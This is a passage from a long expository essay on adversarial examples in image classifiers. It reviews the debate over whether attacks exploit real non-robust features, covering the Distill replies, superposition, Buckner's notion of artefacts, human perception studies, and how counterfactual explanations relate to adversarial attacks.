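| Adversarial, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Normal, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Normal, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Under a three-step attack, changing only the training images raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%, so the vulnerability must depend at least partly on the data. Under an eight-step attack, the benefit almost disappears, while the adversarially trained network still classifies 61.6% of images correctly. Either the robust dataset still contains non-robust features, or networks have a weakness that no choice of training images removes.

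### Objections and replies

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Some commenters questioned whether the mislabelled pictures isolate non-robust features as cleanly as the paper claimed.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that visible, robust features could help the new network too. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), illustrates this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If we assign labels at random, the feature does not predict them. But an attack towards the assigned label can move the feature by, say, 0.1 in that direction, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A new network could learn this correlation and use it to recognise real cats. Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

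This objection works only for random targets. Under the fixed rule, a cat with the label "dog" still has a feature value of about 0.9, so the feature's correlation with the new label is about −0.9. A network that used the feature would therefore get ordinary pictures wrong. The objection weakens the 63.3% result but not the 43.7% result.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes two forms a non-robust feature could take. One is an ensemble of many weak cues, like the average of the 10,000 above. The other is a contaminated feature, the sum of a robust feature that predicts the label and a non-robust one that does not. This sum can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even though its fragile part carries no information about the picture. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that the fixed-rule experiment rules out contaminated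 features as the explanation of their results. An attack on such a feature would change the useless part and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary pictures.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) pointed out that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes on unperturbed pictures. For example, a mediocre network might label a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs in its training pictures had green backgrounds. A new network trained on that error learns to associate green with "frog" and gets some real frogs right. Wrong labels can therefore pass on what the original network has learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but they say this supports their claim. The effect also occurs when the two networks have different designs, so copied weights can't explain it. And if the perturbations had altered only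 features that were useless on ordinary pictures, the new network would have learned nothing useful from them.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that behave like flaws of a single network. The method attacks one network while pushing the answers of several others, trained in the same way, back towards the correct label. The resulting pictures fool the target network but do not transfer to others. New networks trained on such pictures learn almost nothing. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset of squares on which standard networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the network overfitted. The vulnerability in that case can be explained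 without a faint pattern in the data.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing every bug would still leave some adversarial examples. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. Their actual claim is much weaker than the title of their paper, but the experiments support it well.

### Other ways of training

A pattern might predict labels and still be useless for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, suggest that a truly useful feature should help under several learning paradigms, that is, several kinds of training task. In supervised learning, the network predicts labels. The other three paradigms they tested use no labels:

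- In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar activity patterns for two altered versions of the same picture.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches.
- In diffusion, it removes noise that the researchers have added.

Li and colleagues trained networks under each paradigm on the original pictures and on robust and non-robust datasets made with supervised networks. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's features and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The relative usefulness of a feature set $g$ under paradigm $T$ is this accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same paradigm reaches with the original pictures:

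$$RU(g,\mathcal{D},T) = \frac{U(g,\mathcal{D},T)}{U(\mathcal{D},T)}$$

The lowest value across all four paradigms is the cross-paradigm relative usefulness.

| Features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
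| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

For CIFAR-10, the cross-paradigm value is 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the paper gives 0.134 and 0.672, but by its own definition these should be 0.074 and 0.691. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a paradigm.

Their adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained on the same task, but poorly between tasks, even when the networks had the same design. In one comparison, an attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. But the separation is not absolute, since accuracy fell to 33.2% when Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack to just push the activity pattern away from that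 of the clean picture.

These results do not contradict Ilyas and colleagues. In supervised learning, the non-robust features kept 91.4% of their usefulness, which confirms the original finding. There is a less dramatic explanation for why they do badly when a network trains without labels. Such a network will learn to represent what takes up most of the picture. A picture in the non-robust dataset still looks mostly like the random picture it started from, and its visible objects do not predict its label. When the network fills in a patch or removes noise, a visible pattern ten times as strong as a faint one accounts for a hundred times as much squared error. The faint pattern could therefore be present in real photographs, and predict their labels, even if these tasks do little to make a network learn it.

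Another result suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Li and colleagues also built non-robust datasets from networks trained without labels. When trained on the contrastive version, a new contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network reached only 18.7%. The supervised network had labels to learn from, so it could have picked up any faint pattern that predicted them. Networks seem to learn different faint patterns depending on their training task.

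### Parts of visible things

The definition of a non-robust feature does not require it to be meaningless to people. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a piece is faint enough for an attacker to change, and it looks like noise without the rest of the dog. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to statistical oddities of the dataset that have nothing to do with dogs.

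To decide between these, Springer and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled adversarial pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on pictures rebuilt from adversarially trained networks. If the networks learn only non-robust features from the training pictures, and the test pictures contain only robust ones, the networks can do better than chance only when the two kinds of features respond to some of the same patterns.

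On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets classified 21.4% to 23.4% of the rebuilt pictures correctly, where chance is 10%. With the fixed rule, which guards against leakage, they scored 11.1% to 14.3%. On the nine-class ImageNet pictures, where chance is 11.1%, the fixed-rule network scored 21.8% to 24.4%. Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-rule scores as a lower bound, since visible features count against the right answer in that condition. The fixed-rule results are reasonably convincing on ImageNet but barely above chance on CIFAR-10.

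The rebuilt pictures may also contain non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues took a network trained normally on the robust dataset and used its activity patterns to rebuild the pictures again. The new pictures resembled the non-robust dataset much more than the robust one. They concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which it could do because robust features contain non-robust parts. For Springer and colleagues, this makes the test less clean but supports its underlying idea that a "dog" feature that resists small changes may be built from many fragile features that also indicate dogs.

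According to Crawford and colleagues, robust datasets were never free of non-robust features, which could also explain why they give such limited protection. Li and colleagues had found that a supervised network trained on one was only 12.4% accurate against AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, with changes of up to four brightness steps. They suspected a weakness in the models as well as in the data.

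### Data features and blind spots

Since some adversarial examples use patterns in the data and others do not, one would like to know how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues measure this by showing each adversarial example to four other networks of the same design, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They average the four networks' outputs, $\tilde f$, and compare the result for the original picture and the perturbed one:

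$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is its average value for pairs of ordinary pictures with the two labels. If a perturbation turns "bus" into "bird" and the ratio is near 1, the other networks' outputs have changed about as much as they would between a real bus and a real bird. A ratio near 0 means the attack exploited a weakness specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

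For a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks limited to one brightness step had a value below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% with three steps, 14.5% with five and 0.2% with eight. Blind spots are apparently closer to the original picture, while attacks that are allowed larger changes mostly alter data features. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at eight steps and did not fall to 3.5% until 32 steps.

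Standard adversarial examples and those made to be non-transferable with Nakkiran's method also react differently to ordinary changes. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured both kinds, as they had done with the training pictures. Of the standard examples, 95.1% kept their wrong label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferable ones did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

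Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss, provides further good evidence that blind spots and fragile data features are separate weaknesses. It removed many blind spots but left the data features as fragile as before. At one brightness step, it reduced the share of attacks below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the smallest change needed to alter data features stayed at an average of 0.013 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

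The measure can wrongly count a perturbation as using the data. Networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, may share quirks that come from the design, and a perturbation that exploits such a quirk would transfer to all four. Crawford and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail for some designs and datasets, and that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Training on the mislabelled examples is a better check, since it tests whether what a network learns from the perturbations helps it classify ordinary pictures.

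### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples. In their account, feature directions overlap, so a change in one feature can alter the readout of others. This proposal does not fit neatly on either side of the debate over whether the exploited patterns are real.

For example, suppose the readout of a "bird" feature also includes 400 other features, half with a weight of 0.05 and half with a weight of −0.05. In an ordinary picture, perhaps ten of these features are active, each with a value of 1. Their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical error is √10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16. An attacker can change all 400 features by just 0.05 each, always in the direction that raises the readout. This raises the readout by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if a real bird had fully activated the feature.

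In this example, all 400 features may be good features of the data, and the attack may change each of them a little. But these small changes add up to a "bird" signal only because of how the network has packed its features, and a network that packed them differently would respond differently. Superposition can therefore explain why new networks learn something from mislabelled adversarial pictures only if those networks pack their features in similar ways. This could happen if the packing depends on which features tend to occur together in the training pictures, but then the explanation would again depend on the data. Gorton and Lewis's finding that robustness changes with the amount of superposition supports a causal role in small models, but it does not show how much of a large image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

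### What "real" means

Much of the dispute is about what "real" means. For Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern is real if it predicts the labels of new, unmodified pictures. Some non-robust features pass this test, even after the objections about leakage. Li and colleagues call a feature real only if it also helps with other training tasks, and the same features mostly fail that test. The bugs described by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues fail even the first test, because a new network learns nothing about ordinary pictures from them. On the superposition account, the features can be real even if the signal they add up to is not. Buckner suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts produced by the interaction between a network and the data.

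None of these tests establishes that a pattern is causal in the world. Adversarial noise is not causal, because people still see a cat in the picture now labeled "dog". But if Springer and colleagues are right, a non-robust feature may respond to part of something that does matter, such as the texture of a nose, which an attacker changes too little for anyone to notice.

The most important test of what neuron 147 represents is whether the pattern it responds to predicts the label. We could collect pictures whose noise activates the unit, label them "bird", and see whether a new network trained on them recognises real birds. If it does, the unit may be responding correctly to a pattern that real birds share; if not, its response to the noise looks more like an error. Even a positive result would only show that the noise as a whole contains a useful pattern, which a different unit might be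 detecting.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies partly on patterns people cannot see, an explanation that mentions only beaks and feathers will be easy to understand but incomplete. They think that making it complete requires changing how the network is trained.

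## What counts as an artefact

Buckner argues that a predictive pattern need not be inherent in the data. It can also be an artefact, a systematic and repeatable pattern that arises when a method interacts with the thing someone applies it to. A faint pattern can therefore predict the labels of new photographs without belonging to the birds or buses in them.

### Patterns that a method produces

One of his examples is the Doppler effect. Suppose a train moving at 30 metres per second sounds a horn at 400 hertz. Since sound travels at about 340 metres per second, a person at the crossing hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 hertz as it leaves. The drop is repeatable, and the two pitches are enough to work out the train's speed. But a listener who didn't know about the effect would think the horn itself had changed pitch.

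Another example is the faint checkerboard in pictures generated by early neural networks. These networks enlarged a coarse grid into a full picture by adding up overlapping patches. If each patch is three pixels wide and a new one starts every two pixels, every other pixel in a row receives two patches instead of one, which produces the checkerboard. Once researchers had traced the pattern to the spacing of the patches and its interaction with the data, they could predict where it would occur and reduce it by enlarging the grid before filtering it.

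The Gibbs phenomenon is the closest to what might happen inside a classifier. Engineers often approximate a signal by a sum of sine waves. Take a signal that equals −1 for $x$ between $-\pi$ and 0, then jumps to +1 and stays there until $\pi$. Its approximation with $n$ waves is

$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \dots + \frac{\sin\big((2n-1)x\big)}{2n-1}\right).$$

The sum peaks above the signal just after the jump, at $x = \pi/2n$. With five waves, the peak is at $x \approx 0.314$ and has a height of 1.182. With 125 waves, it is at $x \approx 0.013$ and has a height of 1.179. Adding waves moves the peak towards the jump and narrows it, but its height settles at about 1.179, so the overshoot remains about 9% of the jump.

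A matching trough occurs at $x = -\pi/2n$, so the jump is halfway between the trough and the peak. Someone who had only the sum could therefore locate the jump very accurately, but if they took the height of the peak as the signal's value, they would be 18% too high. The original signal has no peak there, but the peak isn't noise, because the same calculation produces it every time.

Buckner thinks it's possible, perhaps likely, that a classifier's late layers contain predictive artefacts of this sort, but he doesn't identify any particular non-robust feature as one.

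### Green and grue

Buckner connects the question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses differ about emeralds after $t$. Everyone expects emeralds to be green then, but it is hard to say what justifies this.

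The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that is no reason to prefer "green", because which definition mentions a time depends on the words we start with. If "bleen" means blue before $t$ and green afterwards, we can define "green" as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

W. V. Quine argued that some similarities strike us as natural because evolution shaped our senses to respond to similarities that helped our ancestors survive. He thought this gives us some reason to trust them.

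A network that learns from bird photographs is in a similar position. If beaks and a faint pattern both accompany birds in the training pictures, the pictures support relying on either. An attacker can then add the faint pattern to a picture of a bus, so that the pattern appears without a beak. People rely on the visible shapes, as Quine would expect, but a network doesn't share the history that makes those shapes seem natural to us.

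Quine's answer allows that other features may be useful, and he expected mature sciences to gradually replace everyday similarity with whatever features gave the best-confirmed theories. Buckner gives the example of birds with four kinds of colour receptor, which can see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Those contrasts might explain why a mating display works, and it would be odd to call them unreal because we don't see them. He also speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using patterns too complex for anyone to grasp.

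The comparison with grue is inexact because no observation before $t$ can separate green from grue, whereas an attacker can already separate the beak from the faint pattern. We can also test whether the faint pattern carries over to new photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues did with their mislabelled pictures. The riddle still leaves us to explain why a bus with bird noise on it should count as a bus. For an image classifier the answer is fairly simple, because the task is to give the labels that people would give. The riddle is much harder for protein folding, where people don't know the answer in advance.

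### Sorting features

Buckner proposes sorting features in three steps. The first separates features that predict reliably from those that don't, which researchers already check by testing on new data. The second divides the predictive features into those that people can recognise and those they can't. The third divides the features people can't recognise into artefacts and patterns inherent in the data. He would treat the artefacts with more suspicion until someone can explain where they come from. He suggests that Goh's contaminated features are also artefacts, since a cleaner feature could always serve the same purpose.

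For the third cut, Buckner recommends triangulation, a method from sociology. Sociologists don't fully trust surveys, interviews or any of their other methods, but if several very different methods give the same answer, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Similarly, a feature that appears in the same way in many kinds of network, trained with many different settings, is less likely to be an artefact. But the methods must differ in the right respect. Five cameras with the same lens will all show the same lens flare. As Buckner points out, we won't know what to vary until we know which design choices produce which features.

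Buckner's preprint, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), also proposes intervention as a test for telling genuine patterns from artefacts. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had visual migraines nowhere else in the country, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest. But taking medicine to stop the aura would not have changed the trees. He accepts that requiring every genuine pattern to pass this test may be too strict, because some sciences study patterns that nobody can intervene on.

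### Whether artefacts depend on our purposes

Buckner raises a difficulty for his own concept of an artefact. If an artefact is an unwanted pattern introduced by processing, then whether a pattern counts as one depends on what people are trying to do. Someone measuring how fast a heart beats may welcome the Gibbs overshoot because it marks sudden changes in the signal, but someone using the same sum to read off a voltage for a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. In the preprint, Buckner says that the 721 lens flares a fan counted in a *Star Trek* film aren't artefacts, because the director wanted them.

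It seems better to define artefacts without reference to what people want. The overshoot has the same origin in both heart examples, and a lens flare comes from the lens whether or not a director likes it. Whether an artefact does harm depends on our purposes.

If any contribution from the method made a feature an artefact, every feature would be one, because every feature results from some interaction. A beak feature exists only because someone trained a network, and the colours we see depend on our eyes as well as on the object.

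We can avoid this by asking what claim someone bases on the pattern. The overshoot is good evidence for where the signal jumps, because it would move if the jump moved, but it is bad evidence that the signal reaches 1.18, because the sum reaches that height and the signal never does. Calling the overshoot an artefact is therefore misleading unless we say which claim we mean. Similarly, a unit's response to faint noise might be good evidence about the label but an artefact when taken as evidence that the picture contains a bird's head.

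### Four sources

To claim that a feature means "bird", researchers have to collect pictures, train a network, often search for a perturbation, and produce an image or description that people can understand. Each step can introduce artefacts.

Some artefacts come from the dataset. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues removed photographs with large green lawns from a set of cat and dog pictures because almost all of those photographs showed dogs. Lawns predict dogs in such a set because of where people photograph their pets. A network that relied on lawns would be like the earlier bird classifier that relied on water.

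Some artefacts come from the network's processing. The false "bird" signal in the earlier example of superposition, for instance, results from how the network packs its features together.

Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of a cat so that networks would classify it as a dog, attacking between one and ten networks at once. With the same limit on the size of the change, the picture looked much less like a dog when they attacked fewer networks. This is an informal observation about one picture, but it suggests that whether a perturbation looks meaningful depends partly on the method used to find it.

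*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for pictures that make two adversarially trained classifiers disagree. The researchers adjusted 130 input numbers of an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, rather than the pixels themselves. People classified the results consistently. Earlier researchers had adjusted pixels directly, for classifiers of smaller pictures, and the results were often unrecognisable when both classifiers were robust. At least some of the recognisable appearance is therefore probably an artefact of the generator, not evidence about the classifiers' features.

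This list also helps with triangulation. Ten network designs trained on the same photographs would probably all learn about the lawns, so comparing them couldn't expose an artefact of the dataset, but using a separate collection of photographs might.

### Can people see the patterns?

Buckner's second distinction treats non-robust features as ones that people cannot perceive. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an online experiment with 349 people in which the great majority of altered digits remained recognisable as the original digit. This does not show that people could not perceive the features, because a person can recognise an altered 4 as a 4 and still notice that it looks a little like a 7.

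Elsayed and colleagues looked for weaker effects by showing 38 people pictures for only 63 to 71 milliseconds and asking them to choose between two labels for each, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations came from an attack on ten networks and changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, which is enough to notice on a screen. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down. On two networks not used in the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

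People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in what is probably the same experiment, since the numbers of participants match. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control, so part of the effect may come from the perturbation covering important parts of the picture.

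This can't explain another of Elsayed and colleagues' results. They also asked people to choose between "cat" and "dog" for pictures of neither, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People picked the label the attack targeted more often than the 50% expected by chance.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people to guess which label a network had given to a strange picture. The pictures included abstract shapes and coloured static that networks confidently label as objects, digits with visibly altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in the corner, and computer models of objects with an altered surface. Most were not slightly altered photographs. In each experiment, at least 81% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

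Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this way of counting is a poor measure of how much people agree with the network. In the experiments with 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network on one picture in 48 on average. The original analysis counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By this count, about 45% of people would agree with the network if they all guessed at random. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

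| Pictures and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract shapes, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract shapes, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract shapes, guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract shapes, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, match a label to one of 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
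| Altered digits, 9 choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

They also tested what the remaining agreement between people and the network depends on. One picture, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. People can easily choose "volcano" when the other labels are unrelated to the picture, but have more difficulty when the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". For ten such pictures with four labels each, average agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with alternatives that shared a visible feature, compared with 25% by chance. When they made new static-like pictures and asked people to pick one of three, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single picture.

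When the alternatives shared visible features, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance, even for pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks. So agreement between many networks is not evidence that people would see the same thing.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, although they thought this might only reflect the limits of human eyesight. They also distinguished looking like something from looking as if it *is* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to give a label either way. If they are right, some of a network's strange labels reflect a similarity that people can also see but know to disregard. Dujmović and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity is often no more specific than "orange and curved".

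Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes much closer to the invisible ones that made adversarial examples famous. In three experiments, each with about 390 people and no time limit, participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, an adversarial attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions asked for the more cat-like version and others for the more truck-like one. People's answers shifted towards the matching version for both questions, so they weren't just choosing the more distorted picture.

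The effect was small but reliable. Averaged over four sizes of perturbation, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, people chose the predicted picture roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With changes of two steps, they chose it 52% of the time in the cat-and-truck type of experiment, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The pattern therefore slightly influenced people's choices, but this doesn't mean that they could describe it or would ever use it to recognise a cat.

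Some perturbations are much easier to see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that even ordinary attacks produce perturbations with features that people can identify. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), attacks that reliably fool robust networks leave visible traces. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small image changes computed with adversarially trained networks can strongly alter what people see, while those computed with ordinary networks do not.

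Reznik and colleagues used their 1,008 generated pictures to test whether adversarially trained networks use the same features as people. Sixty people chose between the two labels on which a pair of robust classifiers disagreed. Each classifier predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority answer of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

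The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and each person had to side with one of them. The average across the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%. The experiment could have shown that one of the four agreed with people much more often than the others, but it didn't.

A better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These classifiers share a good deal with human vision but still sort pictures differently from people. Buckner treats "robust" and "scrutable to humans" as the same category, but these results suggest that researchers need to measure them separately.

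## When a changed image explains a decision and when it only fools the network

Researchers who want to explain a classifier's decision often do what an attacker does: they change the input until the network gives a different answer. An attacker hides the change, while the researchers show it to people as a counterfactual explanation, a statement or edited input showing what would have had to differ for the network to decide otherwise. If the input is a picture, the edited version is a counterfactual image. (Kim, Lee and Ro use "counterfactual" for a change in feature space, not in the picture.)

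### The same search

The best-known example involves a bank. Browne and Swift take it from a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. A program turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find such an explanation, we look for the nearest input $x'$ to which the classifier $f$ gives some other answer $y'$:

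$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \ne f(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs. If $x$ is a photograph and $d$ is ordinary distance, this computation is Szegedy and colleagues' search for an adversarial example. So the same computation can produce advice for a loan applicant or noise that makes a network classify a bus as an ostrich.

In practice, researchers often replace the strict condition with a penalty for missing the target. If the score is linear, $w\cdot x + b$, and has to rise by $\Delta$, we can solve this version by hand. Minimising

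$$\|r\|_2^2 + \lambda\,(w\cdot r - \Delta)^2$$

over the change $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{\lambda\Delta}{1+\lambda\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, this approaches $\Delta w/\|w\|_2^2$, which is the smallest change that reaches the target and therefore also the best attack. Suppose $\Delta = 1.5$. If a loan score depends only on income and rises by 1 for every £10,000, the applicant needs to earn £15,000 more. In the earlier grey picture with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, $\|w\|_2^2 = 1$, so each pixel has to change by 0.015, which is less than four of 255 brightness steps.

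The two kinds of search therefore give the same result if the score is linear and both measure distance the same way. The results can differ if the score is nonlinear, if the distance measures differ, or if one search has extra conditions. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues as linking the two fields, and uses an adversarial attack to produce its explanations.

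### Attempts to tell them apart

Wachter and her co-authors knew that an adversarial example is a counterfactual, but thought that research on attacks measured distance the wrong way. They suggested dividing the absolute change in each variable by that variable's typical spread (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. This makes variables in different units, such as pounds and years, comparable, and tends to produce explanations that change only a few variables. Most attacks make tiny changes to many pixels. But a change to only a few variables doesn't necessarily explain anything either. Browne and Swift point to experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was enough to make a network misclassify most pictures.

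A second proposal comes from the philosophy of counterfactuals. According to David Lewis, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world where S does. Wachter and her co-authors argued that adversarial pictures don't describe possible worlds because they lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reply that attacks have worked even after people printed the pictures and photographed them with cheap cameras, though they concede that such noise is unlikely to occur by chance. Adversarial pictures are therefore possible but improbable, and since probability comes in degrees, it gives no sharp line between fooling and explaining.

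Browne and Swift's own answer is that the difference lies in what the variables mean. The applicant understands what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to someone who asks why a network answered "building". They suggest stating explanations in terms of hidden units instead. For instance, the network might have labelled a picture "car" if a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had been at 0.87 instead of 0.32. This would work only if the unit really stood for hubcaps, which is hard to establish, as the example of neuron 147, the apparent bird-head detector, shows.

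Freiesleben (2021) objects in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that people can also fool a classifier through meaningful variables. Suppose a bank's program has learned to rate applicants with more pets as more likely to repay their loans. An applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. She has tricked the program by misreporting a variable that everyone understands.

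Freiesleben proposes two other differences. The more important one is that an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to its true label, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly. If an image classifier were always right, we could still start from a 3 and search for the most similar picture that it labels 9. That picture would be a counterfactual, but it would really show a 9, so this classifier would have no adversarial examples.

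The other difference is how close the changed input must be to the original. An adversarial example only has to be within some distance $\epsilon$, but a counterfactual has to be the nearest input that gets a different answer. Otherwise, it may include changes that had no effect on the answer. For example, a loan program might ignore gender. If we show a rejected woman a successful applicant who earns more and is also a man, she may wrongly conclude that her gender counted against her.

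Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to fool image classifiers but not loan programs. Training pictures cover only a tiny fraction of possible pictures, and pictures from different classes are far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably outside the range of the training data, where the network's answers are unreliable. Loan data have fewer variables with simpler relationships, and researchers often add conditions to the search that keep the result realistic.

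The true label is a good way to separate the concepts where there is one. (Browne and Swift point out that when a program decides who gets a loan, there may be no independent standard for its decision to match.) But the true label doesn't determine which changed images explain a decision. Suppose we paint a pond behind a bus and the network now answers "bird". The answer is wrong, but the picture is a very good explanation because it shows that the network relies on water. An edited picture may also have a correct label and not help us much in understanding why the network gave it. For a changed image to explain a decision, people have to recognise the change, and that change has to be the one that altered the network's answer.

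### Making the change recognisable

Qiao and colleagues describe methods that find the region, such as a bird's head, that best distinguishes two contrasting photographs and paste it from one into the other.

Other methods use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. They change the code instead of the pixels, which rules out any noise that the generator can't produce. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) did this for face classifiers in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, using existing generators that need not have been trained on the classifier's data.

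Diffusion models can also generate the pictures by gradually removing noise while the classifier guides the result. Another approach uses the gradients of adversarially trained networks, which tend to point towards visible changes, whereas the gradients of ordinary networks look noisy.

These methods produce much better pictures, but they add a second network whose training also shapes the result. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), for example, several methods change a handwritten 9 until a simple classifier labels it a 7. One method's result looks like an adversarial example. Another method, REVISE, uses a separate generative model, so its explanations "no longer depend exclusively on the black-box model itself". *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns of a similar bias when a method relies on an outside encoder that isn't aligned with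 the classifier.

If the edited digit has a clear crossbar, the classifier may rely on crossbars. But the generator may also draw 7s with crossbars while the classifier responds to something else.

### A diffusion method step by step

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, studied two closely related methods, DVCE and DiME. Both rely on a diffusion model that has learned to reverse the gradual addition of noise to photographs over $T$ steps. To turn a cheetah into a leopard, the procedure is roughly as follows:

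1. Add noise to the photograph up to step $T/2$, which hides the details but keeps the rough layout.
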